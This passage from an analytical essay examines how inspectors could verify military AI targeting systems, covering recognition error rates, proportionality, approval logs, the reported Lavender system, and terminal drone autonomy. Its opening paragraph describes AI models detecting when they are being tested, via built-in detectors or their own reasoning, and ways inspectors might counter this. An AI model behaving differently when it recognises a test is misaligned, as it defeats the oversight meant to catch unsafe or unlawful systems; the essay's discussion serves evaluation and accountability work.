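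The vision model in a small drone can't reason about inspectors, so the danger is that somebody built in a way to detect tests. A headquarters model might have a built-in detector too, or it might recognise a test through its own reasoning. Inspectors could reduce the risk by replaying real requests from the headquarters, which look less like a test because they weren't written as one. The army would have to let inspectors use classified material for this.

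### Errors that a test can score

Target recognition is fairly easy to score. Testers show the system pictures of military and civilian vehicles and count the military ones it misses and the civilian ones it flags. The results have to be interpreted in light of the traffic where the system will be used, because even a system with low error rates can propose many civilian targets if most vehicles are civilian. For example, a drone might find 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 1 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it would flag 19 military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so about a third of its proposed targets would be civilian.

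Such a score also depends on who labelled the pictures. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, describes a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan wants armies to test their systems on thousands of ambiguous scenes like this. Such tests would be useful, but often the picture doesn't show whether the driver is a fighter. The label then depends on other intelligence, and the test measures agreement with whoever judged that intelligence.

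Proportionality is even harder to verify. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but there is no common unit for measuring the destruction of a command post against damage to a clinic. Legality also depends on what a commander could reasonably expect at the time, so an attack that killed no civilians might still have been unlawful.

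Callahan accepts that a simple accuracy score won't work, and proposes testing a system's reasoning on simulated problems. Testers could check whether it suggests a smaller bomb when a school is nearby, or advises against a strike whose expected harm is plainly excessive. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops such tests, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but it is still a sensible way to find bad systems. Testers could also measure the errors in a system's casualty estimates, and check that it never recommends a strike more strongly when the only change is that civilians have been added to the scene.

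None of this produces a pass mark for lawfulness. If six out of ten experienced military lawyers would approve a strike and four would refuse, neither answer from the system is clearly a failure, so the rule of three cannot be applied, because it depends on identifying failures. Two governments could agree on a set of extreme cases that any lawyer would decide the same way. A system that got those wrong would be unfit for use, but most real disputes concern the cases in between.

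The Pentagon also requires lawyers to review each weapon before it enters service. For counter-drone weapons, Hegseth wants them to finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Such a review can establish that a weapon is capable of lawful use, but not that every attack with it will be lawful.

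### What a record of approval proves

Since tests can't settle these judgments, supporters of human control want a person to make them. Armies can keep a secure log showing that a particular officer's key was used to approve a particular target at a particular time. But the log doesn't show whether the officer exercised judgment, which requires time to think, enough information to disagree with the machine, and the freedom to refuse.

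In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army authorised its wide use after checking a random sample of several hundred and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

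A log that records only approvals would be consistent with both accounts, because in each a person approves every strike. The time spent on each approval would help distinguish them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Examining each name properly would have taken far longer, and the extra hours would appear in the staff rosters.

How often officers reject a system's proposed targets also helps show whether they are checking them. If the system is wrong about one target in ten, an officer who approves 400 in a row has probably let through about 40 mistakes. But without a separate estimate of the error rate, a record with no rejections could mean either that the system was very accurate or that nobody was checking it.

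Inspectors could test the officer too. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice, and an army could insert plainly wrong targets during exercises. By the rule of three, an officer who rejected all 30 of 30 such targets would probably miss fewer than 10 per cent of such errors. But people behave better when they suspect a test, and an exercise doesn't reproduce the exhaustion of a third night without sleep.

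Inspectors would find the least evidence about whether officers are free to refuse targets. An officer whose commander expects 50 targets a day may approve doubtful ones without anyone giving an improper order. Inspectors would have to use personnel files and interviews to find out what happened to officers who refused, and armies would be reluctant to provide either.

Some future systems may not record a person's decision to approve an attack. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if a person only monitors, the log of a normal attack would show that nobody intervened, and not whether the officer watched closely and agreed or had left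 the room.

### The last 500 metres

Even a careful decision to strike can be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the final 500 metres. This helps when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chose the target, so it doesn't need the directive's senior review.

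A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels more than 300 metres and could pass behind a bus or join a line of similar trucks. The record would show that the operator approved the truck before the drone took over, but not which vehicle the drone hit, because the link may have failed and the explosion destroys the camera.

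Approving a group of targets lengthens the gap between approval and attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a lone tank that may have belonged to the formation, or whether the drone is choosing its own target.

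A test can supply part of the information missing from the record. Inspectors could fly the drone at moving vehicles with the link cut, have other vehicles cross its path, and count how often it switches to the wrong one. If it made 300 independent approaches without switching, they could put the rate below about 1 in 100. In a campaign of 10,000 attacks, that would still allow up to 100 in which the drone struck a different vehicle from the one a person had approved, and each would have a valid approval on file.
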